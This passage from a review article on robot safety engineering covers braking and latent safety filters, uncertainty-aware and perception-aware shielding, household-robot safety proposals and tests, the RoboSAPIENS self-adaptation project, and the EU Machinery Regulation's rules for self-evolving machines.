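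The engineer could assume that the floor is always slippery. The robot would then have to slow to about 1.5 m/s wherever it needed to stop within 1.6 metres, even on a dry day. A distance sensor that reads a metre too far would cause a worse collision. On a dry floor, with the original value of *b*, the filter would trigger the stop only 0.6 metres from the wall. The robot would cover that distance before it began to brake, and would hit the wall at the full 2 m/s.

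### Filters that learn what failure looks like

Nobody has a formula like this for spilling a drink or knocking over a stack of blocks. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) introduced latent safety filters, which learn the limits from images. They start with a world model, a neural network that compresses camera images into a short list of numbers, called the latent state *z*, and predicts how an action will change *z*. A second network learns from labelled examples to give *z* a score *ℓ*(*z*), which is negative when a failure such as a spill has happened.

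The filter also has to know when a failure has become unavoidable. In simplified form, it learns a value

*V*(*z*) = min{*ℓ*(*z*), max *V*(*z*′)},

where *z*′ is the predicted next state and the maximum is over all the actions the robot could take. *V* is thus the worst score the robot will reach even if it always chooses the safest action. It plays the same part as *h* in the stopping example. If a proposed action leads to a state where *V* is above a small threshold, the filter permits it. Otherwise the filter carries out the safest action it has learned.

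The 2025 experiments tested the filter in simulation and on real hardware, including on tasks where it had to prevent spills. It worked both when a learned policy controlled the robot and when a person controlled it remotely. But the researchers left the uncertainty in each learned part, and any theoretical or statistical assurance, to future work.

In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025), Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy show why the uncertainty matters. They trained a world model on pictures of a simulated car but left out any in which it entered one of two forbidden areas. When they used the model to predict what would happen if the car drove into that area, the car in the prediction jumped to a safe place. A filter that relied on this prediction would permit the drive.

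Their solution, UNISafe, treats an unfamiliar prediction as a failure. The researchers train several networks to make the same prediction from different random starting values. The networks tend to agree where they have plenty of data and disagree where they don't. UNISafe turns the disagreement into a number *u* and replaces the score with

min{*ℓ*(*z*), *κ*(*ε* − *u*)},

where *ε* is the largest acceptable disagreement and *κ* is a positive scaling factor. The score becomes negative if either a known failure occurs or *u* exceeds *ε*. Because *V* depends on predicted future scores, the filter can turn the robot back before it reaches unfamiliar territory, whereas an ordinary detector would raise an alarm only on arrival.

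A prediction can also be uncertain because the outcome is partly random, as when a wobbling block may fall either way. If all the networks give the same odds, UNISafe does not count the situation as unfamiliar. Seo and colleagues tested the method on three tasks that relied on camera images. In one, a person guided a robot arm through a game of Jenga, in which players pull blocks from a tower without toppling it. They report that the filter prevented failures even though the training data covered only some of the possible kinds of failure.

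UNISafe sets *ε* by conformal calibration, which limits only false alarms, as it did with the robot arms. The filter can still miss an unfamiliar situation if all the networks make the same wrong prediction. This is more likely because they learn from the same world model and data.

In *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro and Mangal (2026) address the related problem of a safety filter whose information about the robot's position may be wrong. They assume that engineers know how the robot moves and have labelled images showing how often its network misreads each position. They use these images to calculate a range for each error rate. The filter combines the ranges with the readings so far and permits an action only if it is sufficiently likely to be safe under every error rate in the ranges.

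In their worked example, a robot is in one of two places, and an action is safe only in the first. Before the latest reading, the chance that it is in the first place is between 40% and 60%. The network then reports the first place. It makes that report 70–90% of the time when the robot is there and 20–40% of the time when the robot is in the second place. The least favourable combination gives

(0.4 × 0.7) / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 0.54.

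If the engineer requires a 60% chance of safety, the filter blocks the action. A filter that used the middle of each range would calculate a chance of about 73% and allow it.

Scarbro and Mangal tested several versions on four simulated problems, including one based on TaxiNet, and report better safety than existing methods. The version with a guarantee was too slow for the largest problems, and the faster version has no guarantee. The guarantee applies only if the true error rates lie within the ranges. If the labelled images all came from the morning, the afternoon shadow could push the error rates well outside them.

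### Is a simple safety layer enough?

The main objection to all these arrangements is that they only move the problem to the safety layer. The guarantee depends on that layer's model and sensors, which may be wrong precisely when the robot is outside its design conditions. Examples include the slippery floor, the shadow missing from the taxi proof, and the predicted car that jumped away from the forbidden area.

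Defenders of runtime assurance reply that a simple layer is much easier to check. This is convincing for the wheeled robot, whose filter depends on a distance, a speed, a reaction time and a braking rate. A team can measure all four on wet tiles, on carpet and with a full load. If the filter fails, investigators can find which number was wrong. Nobody could do the same for a network with millions of parameters. A filter also has fewer requirements to meet, because it doesn't have to make the robot do its job well.

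The reply is weaker for latent filters, because their world model, failure score and fallback are all learned. These filters may still prevent many accidents, but engineers can't check them the way they check a braking formula. In 2020, Cofer asked whether engineers can build monitors and backups that are easier to verify than the network they guard. They probably can for an aircraft on a runway with good GPS, but nobody has yet shown that they can for a robot arm near a full glass.

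It also matters whether the network and the safety layer fail for the same reasons. Suppose a network makes a dangerous mistake in 1% of runs and a monitor misses 1% of those mistakes. If the monitor's misses are unrelated to the cause of the mistake, one run in 10,000 is unprotected. But if half of the network's mistakes come from glare that also blinds the monitor, the share rises to

0.01 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.01) ≈ 0.005,

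or one run in 200, about fifty times as many. A second camera would do little about glare, while GPS is unaffected by it. That makes the variety of sensors in Cofer's design at least as valuable as the proof that its switching logic is correct.

Regulators have not settled how much credit to give such designs. In 2023 Cofer expected neural networks to enter aviation first where a failure would do little harm or where the inputs are a few well-defined numbers, and thought that large vision networks could not yet meet the strictest requirements. Warwick reports in *Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety* that Boeing has since demonstrated machine-learning-based taxiing on a Cessna Caravan in a joint project with the European Union's aviation safety agency. Boeing plans for pilots to monitor automatic taxiing constantly, as they do an autopilot. Pilots have far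 more training than Uber's test operators had, but they too would be watching a system that rarely requires them to intervene.

A safety layer can also check some of its own assumptions during use. Every time the wheeled robot brakes, it can compare its actual deceleration with the value of *b* in its filter and lower its speed limit if the floor has become slippery. This works for gradual changes, such as tyres wearing down or the floor getting damp. It gives no warning of a patch of oil in front of the wall, so the robot's safety there still depends on the margin the engineers allowed.

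## Proposals for household robots and for robots that adapt themselves

The safety system on the taxiing aircraft guarded against one main danger, and its engineers knew where the edge of the runway was. A home has many more dangers, and most depend on circumstances. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a person who asks a robot to clean the kitchen and takes for granted that it won't mix bleach with ammonia.

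Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, want household robots to keep people and property safe even when they fail at a task. In RoboSAPIENS, a more ambitious European project, robots are meant to adapt their own behaviour when conditions change, after checking that the new behaviour is safe.

### Failing the task but keeping people safe

In *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety*, Tsai, Lyu and colleagues at Berkeley (2026) call their goal open-world safety, meaning that a robot should meet its safety requirements in unfamiliar situations, including when it cannot do what someone asked. For example, a robot that cannot deliver a hot drink should still put it down away from people, because refusing the task halfway would leave it holding the drink.

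Their main example is a robot asked to move a desk lamp whose cord has caught on the handle of a glass pitcher near the edge of the table. The arm could follow a path that touches nothing and still drag the pitcher to the floor.

The proposal depends on two properties. Protection validity means that the limits the robot enforces still match the real safety requirement, given the current scene and what happened earlier. Protection viability means that the robot still has a way to stay within those limits. A rule that keeps the arm 10 cm from the pitcher is not valid here, because the cord can still pull the pitcher. If the robot notices the cord only when the pitcher is already tipping, it may adopt a valid rule too late to obey it. For a safety filter like those in the previous section, protection is valid if the margin *h* measures the right danger and viable if *h* is still above zero.

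Tsai and colleagues assume that nothing can bypass the safety mechanism, and that the robot has enough information, time and control to act safely. The second assumption excludes some of the hardest cases. Ingenuity lacked a reliable speed estimate on its last descent, and Cruise's car did not detect the woman underneath it.

The paper makes an argument and reports no new experiments. The lamp and other household scenes are thought experiments. The experimental evidence comes from other groups, each of which tested only part of what the proposal requires.

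### Misreading the scene

*Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (Brunke, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a safety filter that treats a cup of water differently from a dry sponge. Software first builds a labelled 3D map of the scene from camera images. A language model then answers questions about the object in the robot's hand and each object nearby, such as whether it is unsafe to hold the cup above the laptop, whether the arm should approach slowly and whether it may tilt the cup. To enforce "not above the laptop", the filter extends the laptop's shape upwards beyond the arm's reach and uses a barrier condition to keep the hand out of that space.

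People steered the arm by remote control along 40 paths with each of three set-ups. When the arm carried water near a laptop and books, it broke a rule 59% of the time with no filter, 42% with a filter that only prevented collisions, and never with the new filter. In a kitchen, the new filter also stopped learned policies from putting a metal cup in a microwave or a spray can on a stove.

The team counted violations of rules that its own language model had written, so the zero shows that the filter enforced those rules, not that the rules were right. A separate test used more than 50 constraints with known answers. The language model found 99% of the constraints it should have, but only 60% of those it proposed were correct. A missing rule is more dangerous than an unnecessary one, which mainly makes a robot less useful. If a room needs 20 rules and each has an independent 1% chance of being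 missed, the robot will have all of them only about 82% of the time (0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82). The team had adjusted its questions until the results on its validation data were good enough, so the miss rate may be higher in a new kitchen.

The filter can keep the hand out of a region, slow its approach or limit how far it tilts an object, but none of these limits accounts for a cord that pulls on a pitcher. *Foundation-Model-Guided Topology-Aware Semantic Risk Fields for Manipulation* (2026) uses more detailed maps, in which risk also depends on direction and how objects are arranged, but its tests were in simulated homes.

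Brunke's team mapped each scene beforehand. In *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots*, Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues (2026) wanted a mobile robot to work out the safety rules as it enters an unfamiliar place. Their system, CORE, gives camera images to a vision-language model, which describes safe and unsafe regions in a small vocabulary. For example, it might label ON(floor) as safe and AROUND(wet floor sign) as unsafe. Other software finds these regions in the image and marks them on a map of 20-centimetre squares. A barrier condition then keeps the robot within the safe squares.

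In half of 60 simulated trials, the robot's ordinary controller directed it toward unsafe areas, such as past a line of traffic cones. CORE handled 93.3% of these trials correctly. A version that had to write its rules before setting out handled 16.6% correctly, and ordinary obstacle avoidance handled none.

The researchers then ran 30 laboratory trials with Spot, the four-legged robot from the first section. CORE succeeded in 26 of them (86.6%). In one of the four failures, the model wrote a rule so cautious that it blocked a safe route. In the others, the software misidentified an object or put a boundary in the wrong place. The robot never crossed a boundary that CORE had placed correctly.

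Tsai and colleagues conclude that the weak point is interpretation rather than enforcement. The trials support this, but they were few. By the rule of three, 30 trials without an enforcement failure are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 10%. CORE failed in two of the 15 trials with an unsafe destination, which is compatible with a failure rate from about 2% to 40%. Those 15 trials covered only three tasks, each run five times.

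CORE's language model is also slow, taking 4.1 seconds per image on a data-centre processor. At 1 m/s, a robot would travel 4.1 metres in that time, slightly more than the four metres of safe space that the team's safety calculation assumes at the start. In some simulated failures, the model produced the right rule too late to prevent unsafe behaviour.

### Forgetting what happened earlier

A robot can also interpret the current scene correctly and still lack a fact about the past. In another thought experiment by Tsai and colleagues, a robot wipes up paint with a dark cloth, and someone interrupts it while it is rinsing the cloth. Later, someone asks it to wipe a light-coloured chair. The folded cloth looks clean, and the task record may list it as cleaned. The robot should check that particular cloth or wash it again before using it.

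Engineers can write rules about the order of events in temporal logic. Huang, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *SafeManip*, use rules such as

□(*released* → ◇*settled*).

The box means "at every moment" and the diamond means "at some later moment", so the rule requires any object the robot releases to come to rest eventually. A similar rule applies after contamination and forbids contact with clean things until the robot has sanitised whatever was contaminated.

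The team used such rules to check seven robot models on 90 simulated tasks. On simple tabletop tasks, the models that succeeded more often also broke fewer rules per opportunity. On 50 kitchen tasks, the more successful models tended, if anything, to break more rules, though with only five models this could be chance. When the robots plated and served food, successful runs had about 0.10 violations per opportunity, compared with about 0.06 for all runs. A robot can evidently finish a job unsafely, so developers need to measure safety separately from success.

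SafeManip does not show that a real robot can keep track of such rules, because its monitor reads the position of every object and every contact directly from the simulator. A real robot has to estimate these with cameras and touch sensors, and it might record a failed rinse as successful. Tsai and colleagues therefore suggest storing each restriction with the object it concerns and the evidence needed to lift it, and keeping the restriction in place if that evidence is missing.

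### Running out of safe actions

A robot that understands the danger may still have no good way to respond, and what it is carrying can decide this. Hynninen and Kyrki (2026), in *Model-Predictive Spill-Free Emergency Stopping for Liquid-Manipulating Robots*, tested emergency stops on an arm carrying water in a container 8 cm wide. Their controller models the water as a pendulum and looks for the quickest stop that keeps the surface from tilting more than five degrees relative to the container. They compared it with a controller that stopped smoothly but ignored the water. These are the results with water 6 cm deep:

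| Point in the movement | Controller | Stopping time | Greatest tilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Ignores the water | 0.72 s | 26.4° |
| First | Models the water | 0.99 s | 5.0° |
| Second | Ignores the water | 0.70 s | 8.9° |
| Second | Models the water | 0.68 s | 5.7° |

The water rises at the edge of the container by its radius times the tangent of the tilt. At 26.4 degrees that is

4 cm × tan(26.4°) ≈ 2.0 cm,

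enough to spill from a container filled to within 2 cm of the rim. At five degrees it is only 0.35 cm.

At the first stopping point, the arm was moving at about 0.5 m/s. If it had slowed steadily, it would have travelled roughly 18 cm in the quick stop and 24 cm in the gentle one. With a person 20 cm away, a robot carrying an empty container could stop in time. Unless it had started to brake earlier, a robot carrying a full one would have to either hit the person or spill the contents, which is a loss of viability. At the second point, though, the gentle stop took no longer than the quick one, so protecting the load does not always make stopping slower.

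The experiment used a fixed arm, and the controller treats movement in every direction as equally safe. The results show that the right way to stop depends on the load, but not how to choose between a spill and a collision.

### Testing in pairs

To test for these failures, Tsai and colleagues propose pairs of runs that differ only in the fact on which safety depends.

| What could go wrong | What stays the same | What changes | What testers measure |
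|---|---|---|---|
| The robot misreads the scene | The request and the positions of lamp and pitcher | Whether the cord can pull the pitcher | Whether the pitcher moves or spills |
| It forgets earlier events | The final scene | Whether the robot verified the cleaning, was interrupted, or only recorded it as done | Paint left on the cloth and the fabric |
| It has no safe action left | The delivery and the obstacle in its path | The load, floor grip, clearance and timing | Contact, spills, balance and human help |

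Paired tests expose strategies that would look good in a single test. A robot that refuses to move any lamp near glass passes when the cord is caught but fails when it is free, and a robot that ignores cords does the opposite. A robot that guesses would get both runs right a quarter of the time, and would get five pairs in a row right about once in a thousand attempts.

A pair can also reveal a missing sensor. Suppose testers ask a robot to hand someone a cold glass, and then a dangerously hot one that looks the same. A robot with only ordinary cameras cannot tell them apart, however good its model is.

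Someone still has to think of a hazard, such as the cord or the hot glass, before a robot can be tested on it. Tsai and colleagues propose extending the list with an automatic search in simulation. The search would start from realistic tasks and make further changes to the cases that come closest to harm. They would then repeat the dangerous cases in a physical test arena. But a simulator that does not model cords cannot produce the lamp accident. Paired tests can therefore show that a robot lacks open-world safety, but a robot that passes them may still lack it.

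### A robot that rewrites its own plan

RoboSAPIENS began in January 2024 with European Union funding. In *Robotic safe adaptation in unprecedented situations*, Larsen, Ali and colleagues (2024) want a robot to perform at least as well and as safely after its body or surroundings change as it did before. They reject adaptation that merely lets it carry on in a weakened state.

One planned use is a robot that takes laptops apart for refurbishment. Its difficulties include tight and destroyed screws, according to *Identifying Uncertainty in Self-Adaptive Robotics with Large Language Models* (2025). If a screw will not turn, the robot is meant to go through five steps:

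1. Monitor: sensors and cameras register that the screw has not come out.
2. Analyse: software looks for the cause, using current readings and records of earlier cases.
3. Plan: it proposes a change, such as a different tool or more force.
4. Legitimate: it tests the plan in simulation for safety and performance.
5. Execute: the robot carries out the plan and records the result.

All five steps use a shared store of knowledge, which can also be used to pass lessons to other robots. The project calls this design the MAPLE-K loop. It adds the "legitimate" step to MAPE-K, an older design for self-managing computer systems.

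That step relies on a digital twin, a computer model of the robot that can run virtual experiments, and may also call for experiments on the real robot. One of the project's cases is the Norwegian research ship *Gunnerus*, which its owners lengthened by five metres in 2018. The engineers' precise model of how the old ship moved no longer fits. To collect new data, the loop might have the ship steer a zigzag course, which is safe only if there is enough room.

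Every command from the loop has to pass through a separate trustworthiness checker before it reaches the robot's controller. The checker enforces basic safety rules and looks for evidence that the loop has completed its own checks. Larsen and colleagues included it because the assumptions behind an approved plan might still be wrong. If the checks reject the loop's plans, people can update the system by hand.

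### What RoboSAPIENS had shown by 2026

The stuck screw was part of a planned demonstration at the Danish Technological Institute. In July 2025, *Search-based Generation of Waypoints for Triggering Self-Adaptations in Maritime Autonomous Vessels* (2025) still described the project as in its early phase. A month later, *Vision Language Model-based Testing of Industrial Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) described a mobile robot on which engineers had not yet installed the loop.

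Other project papers deal with parts of the loop. *Out of Distribution Detection in Self-adaptive Robots with AI-powered Digital Twins* (2025) evaluates a method for detecting unfamiliar conditions in two industrial cases. *UAMTERS* (2026) assesses the tests behind the legitimate step by deliberately introducing faults into the robot's software and measuring how well the tests detect them. *Human-in-the-Loop Uncertainty Analysis in Self-Adaptive Robots Using LLMs* (May 2026) examines how to help people identify potential uncertainties in the project's four kinds of robot.

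This is useful groundwork, particularly on test quality, since almost anything could pass a weak set of tests. But it does not show that the complete loop can free a stuck screw safely, let alone deal with a fault that nobody foresaw. To show that, the project would have to report how often the legitimate step rejected or approved dangerous plans, and how often it blocked plans that would have worked.

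### Checking a new situation with an old model

Both proposals are open to the objection that the robot checks an action against a model of the world, and that model is most likely to be wrong in a situation nobody listed in advance.

This is a particular problem for RoboSAPIENS, because the loop plans a change only after it has detected that something is different. How well its simulator works in ordinary conditions therefore matters much less than how well it works just after a change. Suppose that 10% of the loop's plans are dangerous and that the simulation never rejects a safe one. If it catches 95% of the dangerous plans, the share of approved plans that are dangerous is

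(0.10 × 0.05) / (0.10 × 0.05 + 0.90) ≈ 0.6%.

If it catches only half of them after a change, the share is

(0.10 × 0.50) / (0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90) ≈ 5.3%.

Sharing knowledge could make a mistake more harmful. If one robot wrongly concludes that more force is safe on a certain kind of screw, the others may learn the same thing.

The trustworthiness checker offers some protection against a bad simulation, but less against bad sensor data. A reviewer whose comments appear with the paper by Larsen and colleagues objected that both checks use the same sensors. In the final version, Larsen and colleagues concede that wrong readings would defeat the system, so they put "guarantee" in quotation marks. The project's small test robot, for example, is supposed to cope with a partly blocked lidar. A checker that used the robot's camera could still detect obstacles the lidar missed.

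CORE's safety guarantee also depends on familiar conditions. Ravichandran and colleagues calculate that at least 90% of the robot's journeys will be safe. But they used 100 images of their own test settings to estimate how reliably the language model detects unsafe regions. If the model detects hazards less reliably in a new building, the 90% guarantee no longer holds.

The harm a wrong model does depends on the kind of error. Hynninen and Kyrki deliberately gave their controller a pendulum length 50% too long. The robot braked too hard, and the water tilted by 7.7 degrees instead of 5.3. With a length 50% too short, the robot was overcautious and the tilt was 3.9 degrees. A large error in one number had a limited effect because the model still described the right kind of motion. Correcting a number would not fix a model of the lamp that leaves out the cord.

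Nor does a bad prediction necessarily look strange, as Seo and colleagues found with their simulated car.

A partial solution is for the robot to gather evidence before it commits to an action. The Berkeley group would have the robot look at the cord from another side or ask its owner. The RoboSAPIENS robot could turn the screw slightly with little force, compare the movement with the simulator's prediction, and stop if they differ. But a small trial reveals an error only if the error has an effect at that scale. For example, a gentle pull on the lamp may show nothing until the cord runs out of slack.

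The objection rules out any general guarantee in new situations, but the checks are still useful. Even a simulation that catches half of the dangerous plans is worth running, as long as nobody treats passing it as proof that a plan is safe. The objection is less damaging to open-world safety, because a household robot is allowed to give up and put the lamp down. RoboSAPIENS requires its robot to keep working at full performance, so it needs stronger evidence that its model is right.

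### The EU Machinery Regulation

Larsen and colleagues overstate the law when they write that the EU's machinery directive prevents the legal use of any robot with a learned element in its control system. Directive 2006/42/EC does not mention machine learning. It requires manufacturers to assess risks and to design control systems so that hardware or software faults do not lead to hazardous situations. This is hard to show for a neural network that decides when to stop a robot, but the requirement does not rule out every learned component.

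Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, the Machinery Regulation, replaces the Machinery Directive and applies from 20 January 2027. It deals explicitly with "self-evolving behaviour". If a system with such behaviour uses machine learning to perform a safety function, the manufacturer cannot certify it without an assessment by an independent body. A safety function is one that reduces a risk, such as stopping the machine when somebody comes close.

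Other requirements apply to the design of self-evolving machines:

- The risk assessment must cover hazards that the manufacturer can foresee from the machine's intended evolution after sale.
- The control system must not make the machine act beyond its defined task and movement space.
- The machine must allow the recording of data about safety-related decisions by its software, and the data must be kept for a year.
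- It must be possible to correct the machine at any time to keep it safe.

How this affects RoboSAPIENS depends on what the loop is allowed to change. If it chooses only the tool and the force for a screw, while a fixed system limits the arm's speed and stops it near people, the loop may not perform a safety function. In another project case, the loop continuously reassesses the risk to workers on a production line and replans the robots' movements. That looks much more like a safety function, and an independent body would probably have to assess it.

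The limit on task and movement space also makes the adaptation less open-ended. A robot may find a new way to remove a screw, but it may not give itself a different job or reach outside its permitted area. The limit is sensible, partly because a separate checker can enforce a fixed boundary without a model of everything inside it.

Technical standards supply much of the detail behind the regulation, but most of them come from industry. Memmesheimer, Overbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments*, had to adapt industrial test procedures to evaluate robots in parks, pedestrian underpasses and a library. One standard uses cylinders and cones covered in a black material resembling corduroy trousers to test whether a sensor can detect people. Memmesheimer and colleagues point out that the industrial standards generally assume healthy working adults who have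 been told about the risks. ISO 13482, the standard for personal-care robots, suits household robots better because it also covers hazards to pets and property, but it too is limited to intended use and misuse the manufacturer can reasonably foresee.
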